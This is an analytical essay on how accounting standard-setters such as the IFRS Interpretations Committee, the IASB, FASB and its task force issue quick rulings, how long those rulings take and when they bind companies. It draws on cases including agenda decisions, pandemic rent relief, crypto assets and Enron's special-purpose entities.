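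The uncertainty became a dispute in 2018, when the IASB consulted on amending IAS 8, its standard on changes in accounting policy. Some respondents asked whether agenda decisions were mandatory, and a few thought they should be. In December 2018 the board decided unanimously not to change their status.

The Foundation's staff defended that decision in January 2019 in the first of several papers for the trustees' oversight committee. They described agenda decisions as "non-mandatory" and argued that it would be illogical to treat them as new rules, because the Interpretations Committee issued them only after concluding that the mandatory rules needed no change. Making them mandatory would also add detail wherever somebody happened to ask a question, even if other parts of the same standard mattered more. The many countries that have to endorse each change to the standards would then have to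 endorse every answer too.

The trustees then proposed new wording for the Handbook: agenda decisions could not add or change requirements, but companies should see the explanations in them as "helpful, informative and persuasive". The IFRS Foundation's *Due Process Handbook Review* (2019) summarises the responses and shows that the proposal satisfied few of the people who cared most about the question. Deloitte wanted the Foundation to give most agenda decisions the mandatory status "they already enjoy in practice". Other audit firms feared that companies would read the wording as permission to ignore agenda decisions. Groups representing companies, along with one regulator and one national standard setter, wanted the Handbook to state plainly that agenda decisions were not binding.

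Deloitte's account of practice was accurate at least in Australia, where KPMG's *IFRS Interpretations agenda decisions* (2019) told companies that they must follow final agenda decisions to claim compliance with the standards.

By December 2019 the IFRS Foundation's staff had changed their position. They wrote in a further paper that an explanation covering a company's transaction "is not optional and cannot be ignored", because the standard itself required that accounting. The revised Handbook of August 2020 adopted this view, and the 2026 version keeps it. Companies must apply the standards in a way that reflects the explanations, which take their authority from the standards.

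The two papers are just about compatible. An explanation can be non-mandatory and still describe something mandatory, much as a solicitor's letter about a statute has no legal force although the statute does. But "non-mandatory" in January and "not optional" in December lead a finance director to different decisions.

The staff also changed their minds about the IASB's role. In January they argued that making the board ratify agenda decisions was unnecessary and would slow the committee down. In December they recommended giving board members the chance to object, and calculated that this would have delayed the past year's agenda decisions by only four weeks on average. They had also considered requiring a larger majority on the committee, nine votes out of 14, but preferred a separate check by the board that owns the standards. That was probably the better choice, since nine votes is only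 one more than a simple majority.

### What the critics still dispute

Critics of agenda decisions see them as rule-making without the full consultation that a rule requires. Their best evidence is disagreement among companies and auditors about how to read a standard. If they disagree, the critics argue, the standard does not give them an adequate basis for an answer, and the IASB should amend it. Critics made this argument in two letters to the trustees in 2019, about an agenda decision on lease terms published during the new leases standard's first year.

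The Foundation's staff answered that people can read a standard differently even when it is adequate. The committee looks at the reasons behind each reading before it decides, and an amendment would impose costs in every country that uses the standards. This answer is partly right, since a few companies may have misread a clear sentence or read it in the way that suited them. It is less convincing when the committee itself splits eight to six. Its members are specialists who have read the staff's analysis and the public's comments, so if six of them still disagree, the text may well not settle the question. Such a decision is still valid unless four IASB members object.

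A related dispute was whether an agenda decision meant that companies' past accounts contained errors. Under IAS 8, a company that failed to use information it could reasonably have obtained has made an error and must correct it. The Foundation did not want to imply this about every company that had honestly reached a different answer, so its draft stated that agenda decisions often provided "new information". Respondents asked how the information could be new if the standard had always contained the answer. The staff replaced the phrase with "additional insights", reasoning that an agenda decision brings existing requirements together in a way that may help a company understand them better.

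The new wording removes the contradiction on paper, but the practical difficulty remains whenever readers must connect several scattered passages to find the answer. The more work this takes, the fairer it is to excuse a company for missing the answer, and the harder it is to argue that the standard was adequate.

Some respondents raised a different problem, that a clear standard can still produce an unhelpful report. In the earlier example of the charging posts, if both hauliers must expense the full cost immediately, they treat it the same way, but their accounts make the first year look worse than it was and the next two look better. The answer makes the two companies' accounts comparable but no more informative.

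France's standard setter, the Autorité des normes comptables, proposed that in such cases the committee tell the IASB that the result was not useful, and that the agenda decision stay suspended until the board had decided whether to amend the standard. The Foundation's staff rejected the proposal because the committee would in effect be letting companies ignore a requirement it disliked, which would be standard setting without due process. The rejection prevents the committee from overriding the standard it interprets, but companies may have to switch to an uninformative accounting method and then switch again if the board amends the standard.

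The committee can at least pass its doubts on to the IASB. Since 2024 the staff have planned to ask members formally whether they have anything to add for the board, and the 2026 Handbook provides for reporting their comments when the board considers an agenda decision. Other requests for changes to the process have failed. In 2019 the staff rejected an appeals process because it would let people override the consultation and might threaten the independence of the board and the committee. In 2024 they rejected another request for a supermajority, finding no new evidence for it. A few respondents did complain that some answers were not apparent from the standards cited or had wider effects than expected.

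### How long companies get to comply

Unlike a formal Interpretation, an agenda decision has no effective date. The Foundation's January 2019 paper gave the example of a company whose financial year ends on 31 December. If the committee publishes an agenda decision in December, the company may have to find old contracts or change its systems within days.

The IASB's view was that a company should have "sufficient time" to decide whether an agenda decision means it needs to change its accounting, and then to make the change. Sue Lloyd, who chaired the committee at the time, wrote in the IFRS Foundation's *Time is of the essence* (2019) that how long this takes depends on the company and the change, but that the board "had in mind a matter of months rather than years". In IAS Plus' *Chair of the IFRS Interpretations Committee clarifies timing of implementing agenda decisions* (2019), she also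 said that a company has not made an error just because its earlier accounting differed from an agenda decision.

The European Securities and Markets Authority, which represents the European Union's market regulators, objected to any allowance of time. It argued that if an agenda decision only illustrates requirements already in force, companies have no claim to a delay in applying them. This argument is hard to answer on the Foundation's own theory. The allowance is easier to justify as a practical concession to companies that acted in good faith and need time to produce reliable figures.

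Several respondents wanted each decision to have a fixed effective date, or at least a final deadline. The staff refused in 2019 and again in 2024 because the underlying standard already has an effective date, and a second one would suggest that the agenda decision had changed the standard. Audit firms have provided some guidance on timing. KPMG advised companies to make the change in their next annual or interim accounts unless the facts showed they needed longer, and to apply it retrospectively by restating earlier figures.

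Two companies may apply the same answer at different times. Suppose an answer published in April requires both to expense a cost that they had been spreading over several years. One has the figures ready and changes its accounts in June, while the other has hundreds of contracts to check and waits until December. Their half-yearly reports will differ for a good reason, but a reader may not notice. The difference disappears from later reports, once the slower company restates the earlier period.

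### Answers on a standard before it takes effect

Several of the 2026 agenda decisions concern IFRS 18, a new standard on the layout of the income statement that becomes mandatory in 2027. Under it, companies sort income and expenses into categories such as operating and investing, with different rules for companies that invest as a "main business activity". One question was about a parent company's separate accounts, which cover the parent alone and show its subsidiaries as investments. According to XRB's *Final agenda decisions*, a list kept by New Zealand's standard setter, the question was how a parent should assess whether investing in its subsidiaries is a main business activity.

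The assessment can change operating profit, the most prominent figure in the accounts. Suppose a parent receives £50 million in dividends from its subsidiaries and spends £5 million on its head office. If investing in the subsidiaries is a main business activity and the dividends count as operating income, the parent reports an operating profit of £45 million. If investing in them is not a main business activity, the dividends belong in the investing category and the parent reports an operating loss of £5 million, although its total profit is still £45 million.

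The committee published its agenda decision in April 2026 without recommending a change to IFRS 18. Most companies had yet to publish accounts under the standard, so they could use the answer while preparing and would have little to restate. However, Germany's standard setter had warned in 2019 that a late run of agenda decisions can disrupt companies' preparations, because they may already have designed their systems around another reading. It wanted the committee to have the power to choose when to deal with such questions. The Foundation's staff saw no need to add this power, because the Handbook does not fix the timing of discussions.

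A second IFRS 18 question was where a company should report gains and losses on a derivative it uses to manage foreign currency exposure. The committee published its tentative answer in the IFRS Foundation's *IFRIC Update November 2025* (2025), and its final answer appeared in the compilation that runs to April 2026. Consultation, reconsideration and the IASB's check therefore took less than six months.

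IFRS 18 also affected agenda decisions the committee had published years before. Because an agenda decision takes its authority from a standard, the IASB withdraws the decision if the requirements it explains have been changed or removed. If the new standard carries the requirements over unchanged, the references are updated. The IASB can also ask the committee to rewrite a decision that would otherwise be withdrawn, and the new version goes through another consultation. The 2026 Handbook sets out this procedure for the first time, though the IASB already followed it.

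In January 2026, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Updates to Committee's agenda decisions for IFRS 18*, the IASB accepted six updated agenda decisions and withdrew one on financial instruments with a negative yield, where a lender in effect pays to lend. It put off deciding whether to withdraw another on reverse factoring, in which a bank pays a company's suppliers and the company repays the bank later. KPMG had cited reverse factoring as an example of where the committee's answers could materially change a company's accounts. If the board withdraws the reverse factoring decision without replacing it, companies will have to work out from the standards alone how to present what they owe.

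## How long each kind of quick answer takes

The Interpretations Committee published its final answer on foreign currency derivatives less than six months after its tentative one. FASB's task force tends to reach a first answer about as quickly, but companies then wait about a year for a rule, and longer before they have to follow it. In emergencies, both systems have produced answers within weeks.

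| Question | Raised | First public answer | Final answer and date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which company is the buyer in a merger (task force) | November 2023 | 14 June 2024 | 12 May 2025; years beginning after 15 December 2026 |
| Preferred dividends (task force) | 9 January 2025 | 25 March 2025 | 23 April 2026; years beginning after 15 December 2026 |
| Cash balance pensions (task force) | April 2025 | 9 September 2025 | Draft rule 10 June 2026; FASB to set the date after comments |
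| Mortgage servicing (task force) | September 2025 | 12 March 2026 | FASB ordered a draft rule in May 2026 |
| Data centre electricity (task force) | December 2025 | 23 June 2026 | FASB ordered a draft rule in August 2026 |
| Crypto assets (FASB alone) | By October 2020 | Refusal 21 October 2020; draft rule 23 March 2023 | December 2023 |
| Foreign currency derivatives (agenda decision) | By November 2025 | November 2025 | By April 2026; no effective date |
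| Costs of the September 2001 attacks (task force) | September 2001 | 20 September 2001 | 28 September 2001; at once |
| Pandemic rent concessions (FASB staff) | Early 2020 | 8 April 2020 | 10 April 2020; optional, at once |
| Pandemic rent concessions (IASB) | By 17 April 2020 | 24 April 2020 | 28 May 2020; years beginning on or after 1 June 2020, or earlier by choice |

The starting dates are not quite comparable. For the merger question, the table starts in November 2023, when somebody wrote to FASB about it. For the other task force questions since 2024, it starts when the panel's Agenda Committee accepted them, which leaves out any earlier wait.

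### A recommendation within months, a rule after a year or more

Since 2024, the task force has taken between two and a half and seven months to make a recommendation. The merger question took the longest. FASB's *Determining the Accounting Acquirer in the Acquisition of a Variable Interest Entity* (2024) traces it to the November 2023 request, which reached the board while it was still redesigning the task force. The new members voted on the question in June 2024, according to PwC's *EITF recommends project on determining an accounting acquirer* (2024), so part of the seven months was spent waiting for the redesign to finish.

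In a merger, the company that counts as the buyer keeps its own assets at their existing amounts, while the other company's assets generally go into the combined accounts at fair value. If a small company buys a large one with its own shares, the large company's owners may end up in control, and the accounts can then treat the large company as the buyer. US GAAP did not allow this when the large company was a "variable interest entity", roughly a business whose control does not depend on ordinary voting rights. KPMG (2024) gave the common example of a partnership that merges with a SPAC, a listed shell company that raises cash to buy a private business.

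Suppose the partnership owns machinery that has a book value of $40 million, is worth $100 million and will last ten more years. If the partnership counts as the buyer, the merged company records $4 million a year in depreciation on the machinery. If the shell counts as the buyer, depreciation is $10 million a year, so annual profit is $6 million lower even though the deal is economically the same.

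The existing rule was clear, but the complaint was that it gave a poor answer, so FASB had to amend the rule rather than interpret it. FASB took comments for 47 days and issued the amendment on 12 May 2025 (KPMG, *Business combinations involving VIEs*, 2025), about 18 months after the request. Companies have until their first financial year beginning after 15 December 2026 to comply (Kofira and Sharp, *ASU 2025-03*, 2025). The preferred-dividend rule came out eleven months later with the same deadline. Both rules permit early adoption, so the deadline mainly gives time to companies that are not ready or would rather not change.

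The pension question concerned plans in which an employer keeps a notional account for each worker and credits it with a market return. Deloitte's *FASB Proposes Clarifications Related to Discount Rate Used to Measure the Benefit* (2026) describes disagreement over the interest rate companies should use to convert the future pension into a present debt. If a worker ten years from leaving has $100,000 in the account and the employer expects to credit 7 per cent a year, the account would grow to about $197,000. Discounting that amount at 5 per cent gives a present debt of about $121,000, which is more than the current balance. The task force recommended the treatment in which the debt equals the balance, as it does here when the discount rate is 7 per cent.

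FASB took four months to consider that recommendation and nearly five more to publish a draft. The comment period then lasted 61 days. For mortgage servicing, Mondaq (2026) reported a planned comment period of 45 days. For preferred dividends, the comment period took up 27 days of the 13 months between the recommendation and the final rule. Cutting consultation further would save little time because, as with leases, most of the time goes to the board's own work and the gaps between meetings. A board could shorten those gaps without taking away anyone's chance to object.

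Of the five recommendations in the table, only the one on preferred dividends came within three months of the panel accepting the question. Many proposed deals in the 1980s had a "shelf life" of about three months.

### Guidance that binds nobody

Standard setters and professional bodies can also publish their thinking without issuing a ruling. FASB and the IASB, for instance, ran a joint group to discuss questions about their revenue standards in public. In June 2024, the IASB's sister board, the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), had no interpretations committee for its standards. IFRS Foundation staff put off reconsidering the role of formal Interpretations, and the name "agenda decision", until the ISSB had considered how to support companies in applying its standards.

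Crypto assets are a useful test of whether unofficial guidance can make companies' reporting more alike. In December 2019, a working group of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants published a guide with no official authority. FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (2022), a staff paper, summarises the guide's reasoning. Bitcoin is not cash, because no government backs it. It is not a financial asset, because it gives no claim on anybody, and it is not inventory, because it is not a tangible good. The remaining category was intangible assets, which includes trademarks.

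The staff paper reported that by 2022 companies outside a few specialised industries generally used that treatment. This is weak evidence that a non-binding guide can produce uniform accounts. The paper does not show how much companies had differed before the guide appeared, and the guide's reading may have been the only one auditors would accept.

Hardly anyone liked the result. A company had to write an intangible asset down to its lowest market price during the period and could not write it up again. If it bought a bitcoin for $40,000, and the price fell to $25,000 in June and ended the year at $60,000, the accounts showed $25,000. Many companies reported the market value to investors separately. The guide could make companies' accounting consistent, but it could not replace a rule that produced misleading figures.

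The institute's guide may even have delayed a better rule. On 21 October 2020 FASB unanimously refused to start a project, mainly because few companies held much crypto. Board members also pointed to the guide, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Accounting Questions Not Pervasive Enough for New Rules* (2020). Requests followed from seven members of Congress, a derivatives industry association and others. In FASB's 2021 consultation on its agenda, 445 of the 522 responses were solely about digital assets, and 308 of those backed one company's proposal to use fair value. Most of these 308 respondents described themselves as small investors or business owners. Institutional investors most often named a different subject as their top priority, so the count probably reflects the enthusiasm of bitcoin's owners more than the needs of people who read accounts.

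FASB added the project on 11 May 2022 and received 83 letters on its draft. Respondents supported a narrow scope partly because it would let the board finish sooner. The final rule, FASB's *Accounting for and Disclosure of Crypto Assets* (2023), requires fair value and came out in December 2023, about 19 months after the project began. Roughly as much time had passed between the refusal and the start of the project.

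The narrow scope also had a drawback. FASB left out tokens that give their holder a right to other crypto assets, though more than a quarter of respondents wanted the rule to cover them. In November 2025, FASB opened a project to bring two kinds of these tokens, wrapped tokens and receipt tokens, within the rule, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 19 Meeting* (2025).

### Seventeen days in September 2001

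In 2001, American companies could report a loss from a rare and unusual event as an "extraordinary item", on a separate line below the profit from normal business. An earthquake might qualify in the Midwest but not in San Francisco, where earthquakes are a known risk. After the 11 September attacks, companies needed to know soon whether their losses qualified, because for many of them the quarter ended on 30 September.

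The task force discussed the question at a scheduled meeting on 20 September and tentatively decided that many of the added losses were extraordinary. It put a draft online on 26 September and met again on the 28th, according to PLANSPONSOR's *FASB Task Force Focuses on Attack Impact*. The task force needed 11 of its 13 votes to approve an answer, which would then become part of US GAAP.

After four and a half hours, the members unanimously reversed their position, which surprised their chairman, Timothy Lucas. Heffes reports in *EITF's Reversal Recognizes Uncertainties* that they changed their minds while working through examples. The airlines had lost several days of ticket sales, but a company cannot list revenue it never received as a loss, so an extraordinary item would have left out much of the damage. The panel also found that it could not separate direct effects from indirect ones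 in a way that companies would apply consistently.

Outsiders had only two days to respond to the draft, and the final answer was the opposite of what it proposed. Chuck Hill, an analyst at the earnings tracker First Call, soon objected in *FASB rules on attacks* (Isidore, 2001) that companies would now find it easier to blame the attacks for all sorts of indirect costs in their earnings announcements, because nobody would make them justify a separate figure. Lucas replied that lost revenue would have raised the same difficulty under either answer.

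I find Lucas more persuasive on the accounting, but Hill had identified an effect on behaviour that a normal comment period might have revealed before the vote. The second meeting was still worth the eight days it took, because if the panel had stopped on 20 September, companies would have had an official category that the panel's own members could not apply consistently.

### Rent relief in 2020

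When shops closed in the spring of 2020, many landlords cut or postponed rents. Under both sets of lease rules, a tenant had to work out whether each concession changed the lease or followed from its existing terms, so a chain might have had to read thousands of contracts.

FASB's staff answered at a public meeting on 8 April. Nareit (2020), the property investment trusts' association, quoted the staff's view that the existing guidance "did not contemplate concessions rapidly executed on a global scale". The staff published the answer in writing two days later, according to Deloitte's *FASB Staff Issues Q&A Document on Lease Concessions Related to COVID-19* (2020). A company could skip the contract-by-contract analysis and choose whether to apply the rules on lease changes. Under FASB (2020), it had this choice only if the concession did not substantially increase the landlord's rights or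 what the tenant owed.

The staff gave up comparability to answer this quickly. Suppose two chains each rent a shop for $10,000 a month with 60 months left on the lease, and each landlord waives three months' rent. One chain treats the waiver as a change to the lease, spreads the $30,000 saving over the remaining term, and reports rent of $9,500 a month. The other treats it as variable rent and reports nothing for three months, then $10,000 a month. Their reported costs in the first quarter differ by $28,500 per shop. Starbucks said it had chosen the variable-rent treatment, according to Intelligize's *FASB Gives Issuers a Break on Tough Lease-Accounting Questions* (2020).

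The IASB instead changed its standard, which took about six weeks. It approved the principles on 17 April, BDO (2020) reported, and published a draft a week later. Deloitte's *IASB finalises amendment to IFRS 16 regarding COVID-19-related rent concessions* (2020) gives the comment period as 14 days, rather than the usual 120, and the board made its final decision on 15 May. Under the IFRS Foundation's *Covid-19-Related Rent Concessions* (2020), tenants could use the exemption in any accounts they had not yet approved on 28 May.

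This exemption was also optional, but a company that used it had to say so, which at least let readers tell which treatment they were looking at. The board gave no similar relief to landlords. Within a year, it had to issue a second proposal to cover concessions beyond 30 June 2021.

Companies in the European Union had to wait longer, because the EU must endorse each change to the standards before it becomes part of EU law. *IFRS 16 and covid-19*, a project page from EFRAG, which advises the EU on accounting standards, dates the endorsement to 12 October 2020. That was four and a half months after the IASB had finished, and the wait was about three times as long as the IASB itself had taken. An agenda decision avoids this delay because the EU has nothing to endorse.

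### Whether answers come faster when they bind less

In routine work, the less binding answers come sooner. The task force recommends an answer within months, and nobody has to follow it. The two of its questions that have led to a binding rule took 15 and 18 months to get there. Agenda decisions have more authority than the task force's recommendations but less than a binding rule, and the one in the table went from tentative to final in under six months.

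Emergencies are exceptions to the pattern that more authoritative answers take longer. The 2001 ruling bound companies 17 days after the September 11 attacks. The IASB amended a major standard in about six weeks, while the task force took six months to produce advice on mortgage servicing. A board can evidently act fast with full authority when it puts a question ahead of everything else, but it cannot do that for every question.

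The emergency answers were also easy to apply at once. The 2001 ruling removed a label, both answers on rent let companies skip work, and none of them required new systems or valuations. A rule that requires new measurements cannot responsibly take effect overnight, however quickly a board writes it, because companies that rush the figures may get them wrong.

Ten cases are too few to establish a rule, and the emergencies are in the table because they are well known for their speed. Still, the ten cases suggest that a body can give up things besides authority to answer faster. FASB's staff gave companies a choice of methods in 2020, and the crypto project left out tokens that many respondents wanted it to cover. In 2001 the task force kept its full authority but gave up nearly all outside comment.

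## Quick rulings that undermined their standards, and the safeguards that followed

A ruling on a narrow question can damage a standard long afterward, because companies apply it to deals that the body that issued it never discussed, and bankers design new deals to fit it. In the best documented American case, a ruling about leased buildings was later used in the accounts of Enron, the energy company that filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

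### Three per cent of outside money

A company normally has to include in its accounts every business it controls, along with that business's debts. Accountants call this consolidation. Voting rights usually show who controls a business, but they are a poor guide to who controls a special-purpose entity (SPE). An SPE is a company, partnership or trust set up for a single job, and its founding documents often leave its owners little to decide.

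Companies used SPEs for "synthetic leases". The SPE borrowed money, bought a building and leased it to one company, which used the building while the debt stayed in the SPE's accounts. In a February 2002 report, a special committee of Enron's board traced much of the guidance on consolidating SPEs to these leases. The task force issued several statements, partly because SEC staff were concerned that companies had no standard practice. Davis's *When to consolidate a special purpose entity* lists Issue 90-15 among the main ones.

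By the late 1990s, a company could leave an SPE it had set up out of its accounts if an independent owner controlled the SPE and kept a substantial investment at risk in it throughout the deal. The SEC's staff would accept no less than 3 per cent of the SPE's total capital, and said the right amount for a particular SPE depended on the facts.

The staff had set a minimum, but it was easy to mistake for the whole test. IAS Plus' *FASB adopts new VIE (ex-SPE) consolidation rules* summarises the old rule without the qualification: an SPE stayed off the books if an outsider supplied all the equity and the equity was at least 3 per cent of the assets. Companies also began using SPEs for deals unrelated to leases, largely to get the same accounting.

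Suppose a company sets up an SPE to buy a power plant for $100 million. An independent investor controls the SPE and puts in $3 million, with no guarantee of getting it back. A bank lends the other $97 million, which the company guarantees. This structure passes, so the company's balance sheet shows none of the $97 million. The table shows who would bear the loss if the SPE later sold the plant for less than it paid, and how that would change if the investor had put in $10 million.

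| Sale price | Investor's loss, 3% equity | Company's loss, 3% equity | Investor's loss, 10% equity | Company's loss, 10% equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $95 million | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million | None |
| $90 million | $3 million | $7 million | $10 million | None |
| $80 million | $3 million | $17 million | $10 million | $10 million |

If equity is 3 per cent and the plant sells for $80 million, the company bears 85 per cent of the loss, even though the plant never appeared on its balance sheet.

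### How Chewco fell short

Enron and CalPERS, California's public employee pension fund, had owned an investment partnership called JEDI since 1993. Because they controlled it jointly, Enron did not consolidate it. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its share for $383 million, and Enron needed a new partner to keep JEDI off its books. Enron's finance staff created an SPE called Chewco to be that partner, and Michael Kopper, an Enron employee, ran it.

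Chewco could not find outside investors, so it got $240 million from Barclays Bank, which Enron guaranteed, and a $132 million advance from JEDI itself. The remaining $11.5 million, almost exactly 3 per cent of the total, was recorded as equity. Nearly all of it also came from Barclays, under documents that let the bank call the money a loan and Enron call it equity. The committee noted that this was not unusual in SPE deals at the time.

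Barclays wanted security for the "equity", so JEDI supplied $6.6 million in cash, which Chewco's owners pledged to the bank. Because that money was not at risk, the equity at risk was at most $4.9 million, or about 1.3 per cent of Chewco's capital. Chewco had therefore failed the test from the start and belonged on Enron's books. So did JEDI, because its treatment depended on Chewco's. Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001 to include both entities.

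| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105 million | $28 million | $711 million |
| 1998 | $703 million | $133 million | $561 million |
| 1999 | $893 million | $153 million | $685 million |
| 2000 | $979 million | $91 million | $628 million |

Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, looked at the deal in 1997 and decided it met the test. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the firm had not known about the pledged cash.

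Enron broke the 3 per cent rule, so Chewco doesn't prove that the rule was too weak, but a company that complied could have reached nearly the same result. Chewco needed roughly $6.6 million more in outside money at real risk, a replacement for the $125,000 Kopper had invested himself, and an acceptable answer on who controlled it, which the committee thought was open to doubt. With those in place, Enron could have kept $711 million of debt off its 1997 balance sheet, more than 100 times the missing equity. A test that depends so heavily on such a small sum is probably measuring the wrong thing. This one measured how much money an outsider had put in, but investors needed to know who would bear the losses.

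In February 2002, a subcommittee of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce took up the rule in a hearing titled *Are Current Financial Accounting Standards Protecting Investors?* Robert Herdman, the SEC's chief accountant, testified that FASB had never dealt adequately with the consolidation of SPEs. The task force and the SEC's staff had tried to fill the gap, he said, "but without an underlying principle the result has been disappointing". The subcommittee's chairman, Cliff Stearns, said FASB had been working on off-balance-sheet questions for about ten years. FASB had drafted a broader consolidation rule in 1995, but businesses rejected it and the board voted it down the following year. The quick ruling became the general rule partly because FASB had not finished a broader standard.

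### A replacement written in a hurry

FASB published what it called a "fast track" draft in mid-2002 and took comments until 30 August, IAS Plus reported. In January 2003 it issued Interpretation 46. The replacement for the failed interpretation was formally another interpretation, this time of the 1959 standard on consolidation. FASB chose that form partly because it was quicker.

Under Interpretation 46, the first step was to check whether an entity had enough equity at risk to finance its activities without further support, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The old test had missed this question. The equity threshold rose to 10 per cent, but auditors still had to use judgement above it. If the equity was too small, the entity became a "variable interest entity", and whoever stood to bear most of its expected losses or receive most of its expected gains had to consolidate it.

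In the power plant example, $10 million of equity absorbs the whole loss if the plant sells for $90 million, but only half the loss if it sells for $80 million. The auditor has to judge how far the plant's value could plausibly fall. Equity of ten per cent may be plenty for an office block with a reliable tenant but far too little for a risky energy venture.

In April 2002 analysts expected the new rule to add about $100 billion of debt to corporate balance sheets (Los Angeles Times, 2002). Accounting Today's *Post-Enron rules on SPEs could wallop Wall Street* later gave an estimate of almost $400 billion in assets, and about as much in liabilities, at just 138 companies. Some of the entities may have been sensible arrangements, but these estimates suggest that the use of SPEs went far beyond Enron.

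The hurry also caused problems. The 2002 draft separated SPEs from "substantive" businesses with their own employees and operations. According to Asset Securitization Report's *A closer look at Financial Accounting Interpretation No. 46*, FASB dropped this distinction in the final text, so the rule covered much more than the draft people had commented on. GlobalCapital's *Consolidation Of Special Purpose Entities* described the test of gains and losses as looking simple but being hard to apply. Ellis (2003), in *FASB Issues Additional Guidance on FIN 46*, reported that in July 2003 the board approved five staff positions explaining how to apply the rule, which was then six months old. The board issued a revised version of the whole interpretation in December.

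Even so, the SEC wanted FASB to improve or redo the interpretation because companies could still structure deals around it too easily, according to projectfinance.law's *SEC takes aim at lease accounting*. The idea of sufficient equity outlasted the complaints and was still in the Codification text in FASB (2015). The merger question that the task force answered in 2024 arose from the rules on variable interest entities.

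### Ten per cent of a loan's cash flows

US GAAP has another numerical test for a borrower that replaces a loan with a new one from the same lender. If the new terms are substantially different, the borrower treats the old loan as repaid, which accountants call extinguishment, and records the new loan as new debt. Otherwise it treats the old loan as continuing with modified terms. FASB's *Accounting for Debt Exchanges* (2025) explains that terms count as substantially different if the present value of the cash flows changes by at least 10 per cent.

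A company might owe $100 million at 6 per cent interest, with five years to run and $2 million of the original borrowing costs still to charge against profit. If its lender agrees to a new five-year loan at 3.7 per cent, the company saves $2.3 million a year, which is worth about $9.7 million today at the old interest rate. Because that is less than 10 per cent of the debt, the company keeps spreading the $2 million over the coming years. If the new rate were 3.6 per cent, the saving would be worth $10.1 million, and the company would report a $2 million loss at once. Both results assume that the new loan is worth its face value and carries no fees.

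The test produces stranger results when there are several lenders, because the borrower must apply it to each one separately. Suppose ten banks each hold a tenth of the old loan, and four of them join six newcomers in the new one, all on identical terms. If the change is under 10 per cent, the borrower writes off the $1.2 million of old costs that relate to the six banks that left and keeps spreading the $800,000 that relates to the four that stayed. It then reports a higher effective interest rate on the old lenders' share than on the newcomers', although it pays them all the same. Sometimes the borrower cannot identify the old lenders, because a custodian holds the debt for them.

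Companies disagreed about whether they always had to run the test in such cases. The task force's Agenda Committee took up the question on 6 August 2024, and on 28 October the task force unanimously recommended an exception (Buch, Davis and Coleman, 2024, *Summary of the October Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force*). A borrower with several lenders would skip the test and use extinguishment if it had either repaid the old debt under its original terms or bought it back at market terms, and had also issued the new debt at market terms after its normal marketing process. Investor members of the task force supported the change because they thought extinguishment gave them a clearer picture.

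One member pointed out that a borrower might repay a loan at face value, as the contract allowed, when the debt was trading for less. The repayment could then be a hidden favour to a lender who had agreed to join the new loan. The panel discussed this case but kept its conditions. It also rejected a requirement that a new lender take a significant share, because a borrower might struggle to tell which lenders were related to one another.

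FASB took on the project within a month (Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 20 Meeting* (2024)) and published a draft on 30 April 2025. But on 18 March 2026 the board put off further work until it had considered the responses to a wider consultation on its agenda, according to Deloitte's *FASB Holds March 18 Meeting* (2026).

In August it began a larger project. Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 26 Meeting* (2026) reports a tentative decision to treat as an extinguishment every change that affects the timing or amount of a loan's cash flows, or the value of a right to convert it into shares. That would eliminate the 10 per cent test. In the example above, the company would report the $2 million loss at either interest rate.

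As worded, the proposal moves the threshold close to zero, so postponing a single payment by a month might cross it. Companies would report more gains and losses and have to value more loans. FASB has offered to let companies that are not public business entities use the principal amount instead of fair value. RSM's *FASB adds project on accounting for changes in debt* (2026) notes that the detailed scope is still undecided and the board may include the paused exception in the larger project.

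The task force produced its exception in less than three months, but two years after it took up the question, borrowers were still using the old test. FASB was probably right to pause, since otherwise companies would have had to learn two new conditions about marketing and repayment shortly before the board removed the test they were avoiding. But by 2026 the exception had become less useful, because a narrow fix helps most when it comes early.

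### When the correct reading gives a useless answer

An interpreter can also read a standard correctly and still produce figures that nobody can use. This happened with the unofficial guide that classified bitcoin as an intangible asset, and pollution allowances are a clearer example of how it happens.

Under many emissions schemes, a company must hand the authorities one allowance for each tonne of a pollutant it emits. Suppose a manufacturer buys the 100,000 allowances it needs for the year at $20 each, and by December the price has risen to $50. One reasonable accounting rule values purchased assets at cost, so the company reports allowances of $2 million. Another reasonable rule values obligations at the current cost of settling them, so it reports an obligation of $5 million.

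The manufacturer reports a cost of $5 million that year and a gain of $3 million the next, when it hands over allowances that it carried at $2 million. It never spent more than $2 million, and the price rise did not hurt it. Neither rule is unreasonable, but the two were written without each other in mind. An interpretive body that may only explain existing rules has to give this answer, because any better one would change how companies measure either the asset or the obligation.

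FASB dealt with the problem in a full standard, ASU 2026-02, issued on 19 May 2026. According to Mondaq, it is the first part of US GAAP written specifically for environmental credits. Under the standard, a company splits its obligation into a funded part, covered by credits it already holds and has set aside to settle it, and an unfunded part. Linking the funded part to those credits removes the false loss. If the manufacturer had bought only 80,000 allowances, the price rise would affect only the 20,000 it still needed. At $50 each, those would bring its total cost to $2.6 million.

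The standard also had to define an environmental credit, separate the credits a company means to use from those it holds for other reasons, and require companies to reassess the funded part every reporting period. This is far more than an interpretation could properly cover. The drawback is the delay, since public companies do not have to apply the standard until financial years beginning after 15 December 2027, and others have a further year.

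### Do interpretations turn principles into rules?

Herdman argued at the 2002 hearing that Enron showed a wider problem with FASB's recent standards. They tried to anticipate almost every case, he said, which encouraged companies to tick boxes and made it harder for auditors to judge whether the accounts met the standard's purpose. Detailed rules also invited financial engineering. Investment banks were paying auditors for letters confirming that a hypothetical deal complied with the rules, and could then use the letters to design real deals for clients. The day before the hearing, Herdman had asked the auditing profession to ban these letters.

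The SEC held to this view. In April 2005 its next chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, blamed rules-based standards for the complexity and misuse of off-balance-sheet deals, according to the Center for Audit Quality (2005). In a report announced by the SEC (2005), staff called for wider use of "objectives-oriented" standards and an end to deals driven mainly by their accounting.

John Dingell, a senior member of the House committee, was not convinced. He pointed out that much of the complexity came from companies and auditors who wrote to FASB asking for specific interpretations, and that they would complain about a lack of guidance if FASB wrote simpler rules. He also doubted that the people at Enron and Andersen would have felt more constrained by general principles than by explicit rules, and thought that principles would give dishonest managers more leeway.

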